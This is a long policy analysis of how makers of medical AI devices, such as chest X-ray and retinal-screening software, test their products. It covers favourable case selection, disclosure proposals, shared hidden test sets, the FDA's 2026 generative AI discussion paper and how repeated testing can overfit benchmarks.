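Recalls also provide evidence about products after they leave the manufacturer's control. A 2025 study linked recalls of AI devices to missing clinical validation. Better testing might have caught these devices' faults before they went on sale, but the link could have other explanations.

Suppose 600 devices are pure software with a 2% chance of recall, and 400 are built into machines with a 10% chance, because machines have more parts that can fail. Suppose also that clinical validation doesn't affect the chance of recall in either group. If 400 of the software devices and 100 of the devices built into machines have published validation, 3.6% of the validated devices will be recalled on average, compared with 6.8% of the rest. Someone who ignored the type of device would conclude that missing validation nearly doubles the risk.

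Sales also affect recalls, because a fault is more likely to be noticed when more hospitals use the product. Careful companies may recall products more readily than careless ones. Validation is often called "missing" only because outsiders found none in the public record, as with the summaries of many FDA-cleared devices.

Recalls are a poor way to find out which products were tested on data that was too easy. A company may recall software because it attaches results to the wrong patient, a fault that testing on harder X-rays would not have revealed. And if hospitals never notice that a product's sensitivity is somewhat low, the company won't recall it for that reason.

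### Why a score falls

A product can score lower in an outside test than in its submission for reasons other than the manufacturer having chosen easy cases. The eye studies contain good examples.

**Case mix.** In London, 76% of the patients with referable disease had only mild retinopathy with damage near the centre of the retina. MONA's software caught 80% of these patients and 98% of those with more advanced disease. If the two groups had been the same size, its overall sensitivity would have been 89% instead of 84%, comfortably above the standard for human graders. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* (Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues, 2024) warns against the more extreme mismatch of testing software meant for hospital patients on scans from population screening.

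Staff in Atlanta routinely gave patients drops to widen their pupils, and staff in Seattle did not. Graders could not read the images from 2.5% of visits in Atlanta and 16.2% in Seattle, and the algorithms generally did better in Atlanta. The drops are a likely reason, but Atlanta's photographers also had extensive training and retook poor pictures, and the two hospitals' patients differed in ethnicity and severity of disease. Comparing the hospitals therefore can't show how much each difference mattered.

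A product's measured accuracy can depend on how disease is defined. Kubin and colleagues cite an evaluation in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another, while specificity was almost the same, at 84% and 86%. A manufacturer could therefore honestly report a sensitivity of 91% while an outsider reported 68%.

Six of the eight products in the English study had a second cutoff, designed to pick out more severe disease. It produced fewer false alarms but missed more of the referable cases. A hospital that switches to such a cutoff will measure a lower sensitivity than the manufacturer did, even on the same patients.

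Running several products on the same cases removes some of this uncertainty. Suppose three products have advertised sensitivities of 92%, 91% and 93%, and they score 84%, 83% and 74% in an outside test. The first two both fell by 8 points, which suggests that the cases were harder than those in the companies' tests. The third fell by 19 points, so there was probably another cause as well. Its original test may have been easy, or the model may perform badly on images from the new hospital's cameras.

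Separating the causes takes a design that changes one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Harder case mix | Measure accuracy for each level of severity, then reweight to the mix in the manufacturer's test |
| Different equipment | Photograph the same patients with both cameras |
| Different cutoff | Keep the raw scores, compare AUCs and repeat the test at the manufacturer's cutoff |
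| Different definition or reference standard | Have one panel grade both sets of cases by the same rules |
| New software version | Run both versions on the same cases |
| Favourable selection | Run one version on the manufacturer's test cases and on a random sample from the same hospitals and years |

Researchers can often do the first five without the manufacturer's original images if the company has published enough about its test and will supply the software. For example, in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) kept a product at its default cutoff and used CT scans to help establish which findings were really there. Keeping the default cutoff prevents researchers from mistaking the effect of a locally chosen cutoff for a change in the product's accuracy.

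Testing whether a company chose favourable cases requires the cases in its submission. Suppose the invented company's software caught 90% of the 200 collapsed lungs in its test, and researchers then drew another 200 at random from the same hospitals and years. If the same version caught 78% of those, the 12-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 19 points. Chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the hospitals and machines would be the same, so the company's cases must have been easier than the randomly drawn ones.

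## Proposals to make manufacturers disclose their data

To judge whether a company chose easy test cases, outsiders need to know which cases it used and which it left out. Some regulators, researchers and patient groups want manufacturers to disclose more of this information. Their proposals differ in what manufacturers would reveal and to whom.

| Information | For the regulator | For hospitals | For the public |
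|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up and sources of the data | Submission; confidential file on general-purpose models | US health-record rule (until 28 December 2026); EU instructions for use | Model card |
| Exclusions and labelling | Submission | Purchase contract | Reporting template |
| Results by subgroup | Submission | EU instructions for use | Model card |
| Every test run | Test logs under the EU's AI Act | Register of tests | Register of tests |

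A company could go further and publish the test images, but other developers could then train on them, which would make the images unsuitable for later tests.

### Model cards and reporting templates

A model card is a short, standard description of a model. In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA suggests, but doesn't require, that manufacturers use one to describe a product's purpose, data, accuracy and limitations, and it includes an example. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the draft doesn't directly address the practical limits on disclosing where data came from, or products built on another company's general-purpose model. A manufacturer using such a model therefore has little guidance on describing data it hasn't seen.

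The National Health Council, a US patient advocacy group, asks the FDA to require companies to explain the AI's role and known limitations in plain language. Such an explanation would help patients, but a company could write one without mentioning any of the hospitals that supplied the test data.

A card has room for only a line or two on how experts labelled the cases. Elfer and colleagues offer a longer template with seven headings: objectives, definitions of every recorded feature, study design, labelling method, image selection, experts, and quality review. Under the last heading, researchers report any changes made during the study and whether the experts labelled every image as planned.

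They tried the template on their own pilot study, in which pathologists estimated the density of immune cells in breast cancer biopsies. It showed that they had not written down which patients and slides qualified, and had chosen slides for convenience, with no further information about the patients. These gaps did little harm in a pilot meant to measure how much pathologists disagree, but they would be serious in a regulatory submission. The template depends on candid answers, and a company with a product to sell has less reason to give them than a research team with a pilot study.

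### What a reader could learn from one disclosure

Suppose the invented company publishes a full card for its test, in which the software flagged 180 of 200 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity of 90%.

| Item | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Hospital A | 100 X-rays with a collapsed lung (91 flagged), 100 without |
| Hospital B | 100 with a collapsed lung (89 flagged), 700 without |
| Size of collapse | 160 large (152 flagged), 40 thin rims of air (28 flagged) |
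| Chest drains | 130 with a drain (125 flagged), 70 without (55 flagged) |
| Exclusions | 40 X-rays that the original reports called collapsed lungs: 25 because the panel disagreed, 15 for poor image quality |
| Reference standard | Three radiologists who saw only the X-rays |

A hospital that is thinking of buying the software can do a lot with this. If half of its own collapsed lungs are thin rims of air, it can reweight the results:

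0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

For patients without a drain, the sensitivity was 55 of 70, or 79% (interval roughly 69% to 88%). If all 40 excluded X-rays showed a collapsed lung and the software would have missed every one, its overall sensitivity would fall to 180 of 240, or 75%. If it would have caught half of them, its sensitivity would be 83%. A careful buyer would therefore expect a sensitivity closer to 80% than 90%.

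The card also shows that half of hospital A's X-rays came from patients with a collapsed lung, compared with an eighth of hospital B's. If hospital A's machines raise the score of every X-ray taken there, the overall AUC will be too high. The buyer can avoid this error by asking for a separate AUC for each hospital.

Suppose the company had actually tested its software on 100 collapsed lungs at each of six hospitals. The software flagged 91, 89, 82, 80, 78 and 72 of them, an average of 82%, and the company reported only the first two results. Every entry in the card would still be accurate, but the buyer would be correcting figures that were already too high and couldn't tell this from the card. The buyer also couldn't tell whether the company had picked the 40 thin rims that its software scored highest.

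### Registering tests before anyone sees the data

Registration is meant to expose the missing tests. Researchers already register many clinical trials before they enrol patients, and a register for tests of medical AI could work in much the same way:

1. The company freezes the model and files a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes the model.
2. It files its rule for drawing cases, its exclusions, its cutoff and its pass mark.
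3. The registry dates the entry and publishes it.
4. The company runs the test and reports the result, even if the result is poor.

If a manufacturer had to disclose every test it ran, a reader could count the tests and correct an advertised best result for the number of attempts. If the manufacturer also had to publish every result, the reader could average them instead.

Existing US registries accept tests on archived data, including four of the trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found. But registration is a much weaker safeguard for tests on archived images than for tests on new patients. A company could, for example, secretly run its software on six archives and then register a test using only the two where it did best.

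The registry could accept only X-rays taken after the date of the entry. For a common condition, the wait would be fairly short. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day will produce the 2,700 or so that the company needs in 27 days. For a condition that affects one patient in 200, the same hospital would need 400 days.

Even with new images, a company can still choose favourable hospitals. If the software did well on hospital A's old X-rays because of the machines there, it will probably do well on next month's too. To detect this, a regulator would need a list of every hospital whose images the company had run the software on, with the results. The company could leave some out, but in the US that would be a false statement in a submission it must certify as truthful. Currently, it can leave out an early run on another archive and argue that the run wasn't a material fact.

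A list of the tests a manufacturer has run would need limits, because developers run a model thousands of times while building it. The list could cover only tests on data from hospitals that contributed nothing to training. A company might relabel a disappointing test as tuning to keep it off the list, but it would then have to declare that hospital as a source of training data.

### The confidential file on general-purpose models

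A manufacturer that builds its software on a general-purpose model may be unable to disclose whether the test X-rays were in the model's training data, because the model's developer may be the only one who knows. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA counts limited visibility into such models among the risks of generative AI devices.

In August 2026 the FDA suggested a partial remedy, a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The developer of a foundation model would send the FDA information about the model, and the FDA would keep it confidential. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a manufacturer could refer to the file in its own submission if the developer gave permission. The FDA reviewer could read the file even if the manufacturer never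 saw it.

According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the disclosure would include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results by subgroup and a commitment to give notice of updates. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares this to a practice in drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule may not want to share its recipe, but the FDA needs it to assess a drug that comes in that capsule.

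Developers of general-purpose models have less incentive to file than capsule makers do. A capsule maker sells to drug companies, so helping them win approval is part of its business, but one maker of X-ray software is probably a tiny customer for a model developer. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) also notes that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The manufacturer would still have to prove that its own product works. The FDA describes developers as having "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

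Developers of general-purpose AI models still leave a great deal undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores these developers out of 100, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the areas where companies were most opaque. The 2025 edition added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time, so the fall may overstate how much the same companies changed.

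Innolitics is more hopeful and thinks developers could use such disclosures to attract device makers as customers. The FDA could strengthen that motive by asking device makers whose model had no file for extra tests on cases collected after the model's training ended. Device makers would then have a reason to prefer models with files.

Disclosures would also need to be detailed. If a developer wrote only that it had trained on "licensed medical images and public web data", a reviewer couldn't tell whether the data included a particular public set of chest X-rays. The reviewer would need a list of the medical data sets, or a way to ask the developer to search its training data for specific images.

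These proposals are not yet policy. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the discussion paper as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Covington's lawyers think formal policy could take months or years.

### The rise and repeal of the US health-record rule

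The United States has already tried compulsory disclosure, but mainly for a different kind of product, electronic health-record software. Most American hospitals use software that meets federal certification standards. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users 31 "source attributes" of the tool, including who paid for it, which patients it is meant for and how its developer validated it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists descriptions of the training and test data among these attributes.

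The rule covers tools supplied through certified record software, whether or not the FDA regulates them as devices. It would therefore apply to the invented company's X-ray software only if the hospital got it that way.

On 26 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule that will end this requirement. The rule, called HTI-5, removes the source attributes and a duty on developers to manage their tools' risks (Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). It takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). ONC had first proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria (ASTP/ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule removes 14, but it still drops the source attributes,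 although most of the public comments on that point opposed removing them.

One reason ONC gave in the proposal, which Healthcare Dive quotes, was that it had seen no public evidence that the disclosures had improved patient care, for example by leading to the removal of deficient algorithms. ONC's point is fair, but it is weak evidence that the disclosures don't work. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC wrote this, and a hospital that rejected a tool after reading about its training data would have had no particular reason to announce it.

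The agency also expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, but this figure covers the whole rule, including the removal of many criteria unrelated to AI, so it doesn't show what the disclosures cost.

Hospitals can still ask for the same facts. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

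### Duties and practice in Europe

From August 2028, when the EU AI Act's duties begin to apply to medical AI, Article 13 will require manufacturers to give hospitals instructions that state the product's accuracy. The instructions must also include its performance for specific groups and relevant information about the training and test data, but only "where appropriate", so a manufacturer could disclose little about either.

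The Act requires much more in the technical documentation, which notified bodies read but the public doesn't. Under Annex IV, the manufacturer must describe how it obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned its data. It must also include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed. This comes closer than the American rules to requiring a record of every test. A manufacturer could still argue that informally running its model on another hospital's archive was not a test, and the notified body could object only if it knew about the run.

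The public will gain less from the Act. It creates a database of high-risk AI systems, but manufacturers don't have to register products there that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Those products belong in EUDAMED, the EU's existing database of medical devices.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* reports a January 2023 search of the EUDAMED database for 14 radiology AI products with a CE marking. The search found four, and none of their entries described how the company had designed, developed or tested the product. Registration was voluntary at the time and has been compulsory for new devices since May 2026, so the database should now be more complete. But if the new entries are like those four, hospitals still can't use them to find out where the training data came from.

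The researchers also used 55 questions to score everything the companies had made public about the 14 products. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. For seven products, they found no public information about the training data. Two companies named the makers of the scanners used for their training images, but none named the scanner models.

Those totals cover more than test data. Many of the questions were about ethics, such as whether patients had consented, and the products averaged only 16.6% on these. On the questions about validation, the ten products with scientific publications scored between 54% and 79%. The study was also limited because the researchers spent no more than ten minutes on each company's website, ignored publications that were not free to read, and had only one person do the scoring.

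All 14 products were sold under the same rules, yet Vara, a breast-screening product, scored almost ten times as high as SenseCare Lung, the lowest-scoring product. The rules evidently left each company to decide how much to disclose.

### Changes in US reporting since 2021

FDA summaries provide a rough test of whether encouraging manufacturers to disclose their data is enough. In 2021, the FDA and its partners published machine-learning principles, one of which was that users should have ready access to clear information, including the characteristics of the training and test data. The audit of 1,012 FDA summaries later found that the average transparency score had risen by less than one point out of 17.

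This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so other changes, such as a different mix of products, could explain the rise. Even if the principles caused the whole rise, it was less than 6% of the scale. According to a digest of the audit published by the company OwnYourAI, 6.7% of devices had a reported source of training data.

Disclosure appears somewhat better, but still poor, for dementia devices. OPEN MINDS's *Half of 24 FDA-Cleared Clinical AI or Machine Learning Devices for Dementia* describes an analysis in which researchers searched FDA summaries and journal articles but found no information on the training or validation data for 12 of the 24 devices.

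There is therefore fairly good evidence that voluntary disclosure changes little. It is unknown whether compulsory disclosure would lead companies to choose more representative test cases, because these audits counted what companies reported and did not examine how they picked their cases. The health-record rule might have provided an answer if it had lasted longer.

### Objections and replies

Manufacturers can reasonably worry about trade secrets. A rival that learned which hospitals supplied the training images, and how the engineers cleaned them, could copy years of work. But this is a better reason to protect details of the training process than details of the test, because knowing the size of the collapsed lungs in a test set, or how many X-rays the company excluded, would give a competitor little help in building a better model. Vara's maker disclosed most of what the European researchers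 wanted to know about its product's development and still sells it in a competitive market. If a fact such as a hospital's name is valuable, the company could give it to the regulator and tell the public only that the images came from a community hospital in the Midwest.

Publishing totals rarely threatens patients' privacy, but publishing results for very small groups can. If a card reports that two patients with a rare lung disease had a collapsed lung at a named hospital in 2024, a neighbour might recognise them. The company can merge such groups or withhold counts below a set number, but this hides results for the patients about whom least is known. Publishing the images would be riskier, because an X-ray can show a distinctive implant or an old injury even after the company removes the name. The National Health Council wants better disclosure and strong privacy protection, including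 removal of patients' identities, and these goals are mostly compatible for tables of results.

Small companies have less money to spend on paperwork. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's move towards regulating AI products throughout their lives raises costs and favours well-funded vendors, but disclosure is a small part of that oversight. Much of what belongs in a model card should already be in the submission. If the invented company had not recorded the size of each collapse, three radiologists could do so for 200 X-rays in a combined 20 hours, with each spending two minutes per X-ray. Free templates also exist, such as DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, which covers the 31 source attributes and which companies may adapt for commercial use. A standard card could save a small company money if it replaced a different questionnaire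 from every hospital.

The hardest objection to answer is that readers may not use the information. ONC justified its repeal partly by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. Michael Craige, who runs the company Precoh, replies in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) that the cards were mainly for hospital buyers and safety committees, who needed them to compare products and check them later. Without a common standard, he argues, each hospital must devise its own questions. He proposes that developers publish the information in machine-readable form, with a record of each version, so that hospitals and insurers can check it continuously. The California Attorney General (2026) also defended the cards, arguing that details of the training data can reveal that a tool may give biased results.

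This reply is convincing about who would read the disclosures but less convincing about what those readers could do with them. To reweight the invented company's results, a hospital must know how many of its own collapsed-lung cases show a thin rim of air, and many hospitals have never counted them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites a related argument by Guha and colleagues that disclosure rules may be cheap and easy to adopt without giving consumers protection they can act on. Public disclosure has one advantage over disclosure to each buyer, because one researcher who spots an unusually easy test set can warn every hospital.

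## Proposals for shared test sets and independent testing

Disclosure can show outsiders more about a manufacturer's test, but the manufacturer still chooses the cases. With a shared test set, one organisation collects the cases, keeps them secret and runs every company's product on them. This prevents a company from picking easy X-rays or leaving out the hospital where its software did badly. A regulator can also compare a new device directly with its predicate, because both are tested on the same cases.

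### How a shared test works

Suppose a public institute wants to test software that flags collapsed lungs. It asks 20 hospitals, including small and rural ones, for 1,000 consecutive chest X-rays each. At the rate in Milvue's French stream, about 1,500 of these 20,000 X-rays would show a collapsed lung. Because nobody picked the cases, thin rims of air would be about as common among them as in the hospitals' everyday work.

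Three radiologists then read every X-ray to set the reference standard, which takes 2,000 hours at two minutes per reading. If a patient also had a CT scan at about the same time, the institute uses it to find collapsed lungs that the radiologists missed.

The institute also has to keep the images secret. Even if it sent them to companies without the answers, the companies could keep them and pay their own radiologists to label them. It is safer to bring the software to the images, as the researchers did in the English eye-screening study, although each installation there took months.

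For each test, a program randomly draws 200 X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 800 that don't. It runs the frozen software on them once, at the cutoff the company intends to ship, and logs the attempt. The company can still test the software on its own archives as often as it likes, but only the institute's result counts, and the regulator can see how many attempts came before it.

The institute has to decide how much of the result to release, and to whom. Separate results for portable X-rays or thin rims of air would help a hospital choose a product, but would also help a company tune its next version to the test.

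Finally, the institute must keep replacing cases, because hospitals buy new machines and repeated use gradually reveals the cases. If 30 products are tested a year and each case may be used five times, the institute needs 1,200 new cases of collapsed lung a year. To find them, it must collect another 16,000 consecutive X-rays and pay for 1,600 hours of reading. Thirty companies that each labelled 1,000 X-rays would spend 3,000 hours in total, so sharing would probably save work.

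### Who could hold the cases

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can require every applicant to take the test | Needs a budget for it, and has to defend its own exam if a product that passed does harm |
| Public institute | Has no product to sell | Depends on public money year after year |
| Independent laboratory | Can grow with demand, because companies pay fees | May go easy on the companies that pay it |
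| Hospital network | Sees new patients every day | May develop, buy or invest in the products it tests |

The laboratory's conflict of interest resembles that of the EU's notified bodies, which compete for manufacturers' business. A regulator could reduce this conflict by assigning each company to a laboratory and paying the laboratory from a common fund, but that would not help with a hospital network's conflicts. A network of large teaching hospitals would also have few community patients, who tend to be missing from companies' own tests.

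Hospitals could supply the images for a shared test set, a public institute could label and hold them, and the regulator could set the pass mark. Dividing the work this way seems better than giving it all to one organisation, but it requires agreements between bodies with separate budgets, which may be why so few countries have tried it.

### What organisations have built so far

The closest American example is the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a repository that the National Institutes of Health began funding in 2020 to collect images of COVID-19 patients. Its organisers publish most of the images for developers to train on and withhold about a fifth for independent testing. They keep each patient's images in the same part and balance the two parts for characteristics such as age, sex and race. They have used withheld images in public competitions, but the FDA doesn't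 require applicants to have their products tested on them. MIDRC also began with COVID-19 and can't yet supply a test for every disease.

Around 2018, China's National Institutes for Food and Drug Control, which tests medical products for the government, built test sets of retinal photographs and of chest CT scans with lung nodules. Under their guidance, Chinese reviewers accept results on such outside databases as supporting evidence and expect the databases' holders to keep them closed and up to date. The guidance doesn't require one official test for all medical AI.

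In 2018 the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, set up a focus group to benchmark health AI worldwide. The plan was for each medical topic to have an expert team and test data that developers would never see. The group closed in 2023 after producing guidance and prototype software, and the Global Initiative on AI for Health took over. Regulators never adopted the focus group's benchmarks as a route to market. One likely reason is that the work depended heavily on volunteers, while secret medical data need paid staff to collect, label and replace them.

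Pathology laboratories use different scanners and software, so a tester may have to rebuild the connection for every product. EMPAIA, a German-led project that began in 2020, developed a common interface that lets different companies' products run on the same slides. The recommendations on test data by Homeyer and colleagues came out of the project, and a non-profit association has continued its work since the main public funding ended. A common interface makes shared tests easier to run, but somebody still has to supply hidden cases and require companies to test their products on them.

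In Japan, the discussion has been about product updates. A company that keeps retraining a product needs test data for each new version. In a 2023 report, a scientific panel advising the Japanese device agency considered whether the company may reuse its old test data. Reuse saves a great deal of labelling, but later versions may gradually become tuned to the old test cases. The panel discussed companies' own test data and did not set up a shared collection.

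In early 2024, a group that included US federal health officials published an article in the medical journal *JAMA* proposing a national network of independent "assurance laboratories" to test health AI. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large hospital systems and technology companies, planned to certify the laboratories. Republican members of Congress objected that established companies might vet their smaller rivals, and in 2025 officials of the new administration publicly distanced themselves from the coalition. The coalition has since turned mainly to guidance and model cards. At the end of 2025, the FDA still did not require testing by such a laboratory for authorisation.

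### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA returned to the idea of a standard exam in its discussion paper on generative AI devices, which produce new text, images or other content. The paper is not policy, and its proposals would not apply to an ordinary collapsed-lung detector.

Generative products are harder to test than detectors. A detector takes an X-ray and returns a score, so a company can test it on a representative sample. A patient can ask a chatbot almost anything, in any words, and RAPS quotes the FDA as writing that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for such testing to be practical. The agency is therefore considering what it calls a competency-based approach. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) compares this to the evaluation of doctors, who also qualify without being tested on every case they will see.

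In the first stage, benchmarking, testers would give the finished product many standard tasks without involving patients. Innolitics lists the ten elements the FDA proposes, and a company would use those that fit its product.

| Group | Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Whether the product sends users for urgent care when they need it, and only then |
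| Safety | Staying within its purpose | Whether users can trick or gradually lead it into other tasks, and whether it refuses too much |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | Whether it sounds confident about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Whether it asks the right follow-up questions before reaching a conclusion |
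| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether users understand it, and whether they come to trust it too much |
| Generalisability | Reliability | Whether it answers consistently when testers repeat or rephrase a question |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
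| Agentic conduct | Acting on its own | Whether it notices when a tool fails and asks a human before irreversible steps |

Companies would set the methods and pass marks in advance. Graders, whether people or AI models, would have to be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. If a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a median clinician.

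For a test to be independent, people outside the company must write or select the questions as well as grade the answers. If a company wrote 500 questions about chest pain and nearly all of them described a textbook heart attack, independent cardiologists could grade every answer fairly, but the score would still provide little evidence of how well the AI handles patients with vague symptoms.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the benchmarks under consideration as reusable tests and data sets. Innolitics goes further and expects a common exam with scores that reviewers could compare between products. This would effectively be a shared test set, but the FDA hasn't decided who would create it or hold the test cases.

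The second stage, clinical confirmation, would use real patients' data or realistic encounters. The FDA lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour:

1. Run the product on past patients' records.
2. Run it alongside routine care without showing staff the output, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Have actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
5. Run a prospective study.

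The second approach probably guards best against favourable selection, because the test cases are whichever patients come in that month, though the company could still choose a hospital that suits its product. The FDA writes that it might not require a prospective study in every case, and it would expect more evidence for products that act more independently or could do more harm. Covington's lawyers note that the agency doesn't say how much evidence each level of risk would need.

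Lenz raises a more basic problem, which is that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write a specification for a product whose answers vary. A company normally derives its pass marks from a specification of what the product must do. Without one, even an independent examiner would have trouble deciding what counts as a pass.

Few products would face such an exam at first. MedTech Dive reports that no device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics disagrees, citing a product from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. In that product, a language model handles the conversation, while fixed rules determine the medical decisions. The two sources may define regulated use differently.

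### What companies, doctors and hospitals answered

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rigorous evaluation but objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It wants tests of specific tasks under the conditions in which people will use the product. This is compatible with a shared test set, and arguably a reason to have one, since such a set can test a task as specific as "find collapsed lungs on adult chest X-rays".

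The Chamber also wants the FDA to develop its standards with industry and standards bodies. Companies know where their products fail, so their advice would improve a test. But a company that helps write a test learns what is in it and has an interest in leaving out the cases its product gets wrong. Industry could reasonably help define the task and how performance is measured, as long as it has no part in selecting the hidden test cases.

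Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Developers know the most about their tools, but they also have the most to gain from a good result. The FDA could hold a company fully responsible for its product and still have someone else choose the test cases, as governments do with car manufacturers and crash tests.

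The American Medical Association has called for oversight based on a product's risk. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors, so the comparison with medical exams may cause legal problems that a plain product test would avoid.

Some of these disagreements predate the discussion paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, thought the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), another industry group, complained in a letter to the FDA that there was no standard way to prove that generative tools are clinically valid. It argued that this makes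 hospitals and insurers slower to adopt them, so at least part of the industry has a commercial reason to want a common test.

### Why a fixed test set may leak

Nessler and colleagues object to fixed test sets for certification as strongly as they object to rules on training data. They accept fixed public benchmarks for comparing methods in research. But they argue that once a company's sales depend on a particular test set, nobody can rule out that information about it will leak into the training process, and that any such leak invalidates the result.

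A leak doesn't require anyone to steal an image, because the scores alone carry information. Suppose a company builds k equally accurate models, has them all tested on the same n cases and keeps the best. On average, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by at most

√(ln k / 2n).

This formula combines two limits. The standard error of a measured accuracy is at most 1/(2√n), or 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases. The best of k scores exceeds the true value, on average, by at most about √(2 ln k) times that maximum standard error. For 100 models the multiplier is 3.0, so the best score is on average at most about 4.8 points too high.

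That is an upper limit, and the usual error would be smaller. If every model is 90% accurate, the standard error is 0.95 points, and the best of 100 independent results would be about 2.4 points too high. Models from one company also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the error further. The error can be larger for sensitivity, because sensitivity is measured only on the diseased cases. With 200 collapsed lungs and a true sensitivity of 90%, the best of 100 independent results would be about 5 points too high, and the upper limit is almost 11 points.

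A company can gain much more if it uses each score to design the next model. The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme example in 2015. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, half of them diseased, and nobody at the company has seen the images. The company submits 100 programs that answer at random but always give the same answer to the same image. Each scores about 50%. The company reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%, then combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined program scores about 60% on the test. With 1,000 random programs, it scores about 79%, but it would get 50% on new cases because its answers are still random.

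No manufacturer is likely to do exactly this, but it is an extreme form of the gradual tuning that leads the FDA to discourage companies from reusing test cases.

Experience with public benchmarks is more reassuring than the theory. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a benchmark researchers had reused for years. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs but ranked in nearly the same order, and the team concluded that the new photographs were probably harder. If the models had mainly overfitted to the old test, the scores of the newest and most heavily tuned ones should have fallen the most. Another team examined 120 machine-learning competitions the same year and found little sign of serious overfitting. These results may not apply to medical devices, where test sets are often far smaller and passing can be worth millions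 of dollars.

### Fresh draws, few attempts and little feedback

Nessler and colleagues object to a fixed test set, but the institute in the example would not use one. It would draw 200 cases of collapsed lung from a pool of 1,500 for each test, so any two draws would share about 27 cases. A company that tuned its software to one draw would therefore have little advantage on the next. Even if the company learned how 100 equally good models performed on the whole pool, picking the best would raise its measured sensitivity by about 2 points instead of 5.

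A company can still get a lucky result when every test uses a fresh draw. If it submits 100 models, each tested on a different draw, the best result will be about 5 points too high. The institute can correct this by testing the best-scoring model once more on another draw and reporting only the second result, which on average equals the model's true sensitivity in the pool. Or it can limit the number of attempts. With three attempts and a true sensitivity of 90%, the best result is on average only about 1.8 points too high.

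Limiting feedback helps even when a company adapts its models to the test results. Suppose the institute tells the company only whether each model passed, and the company stops once one does. When it submits its second model, it has learned from the test only that the first failed, and when it submits its third, only that the first two failed. This is in effect the same as submitting a fixed list of three models, so with 1,000 cases the formula gives a limit of 2.3 points on the average error in accuracy, however the company adapts.

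If the institute instead reports exact accuracy, the first score has 1,001 possible values, and the company can plan a different second model for each. By the third attempt, there are about a million possible models, and the limit rises to 8.3 points. An institute can round its scores if it wants to give more than a pass or fail. Blum and Hardt suggested releasing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

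Giving so little feedback can harm patients. A company that learns only that its software failed may not find out that it misses collapsed lungs on portable X-rays, a fault the company could have fixed. After a failure, the institute could name the group of cases the software handled poorly and use new cases from that group in the next test. This gives away some information but probably leads to better products.

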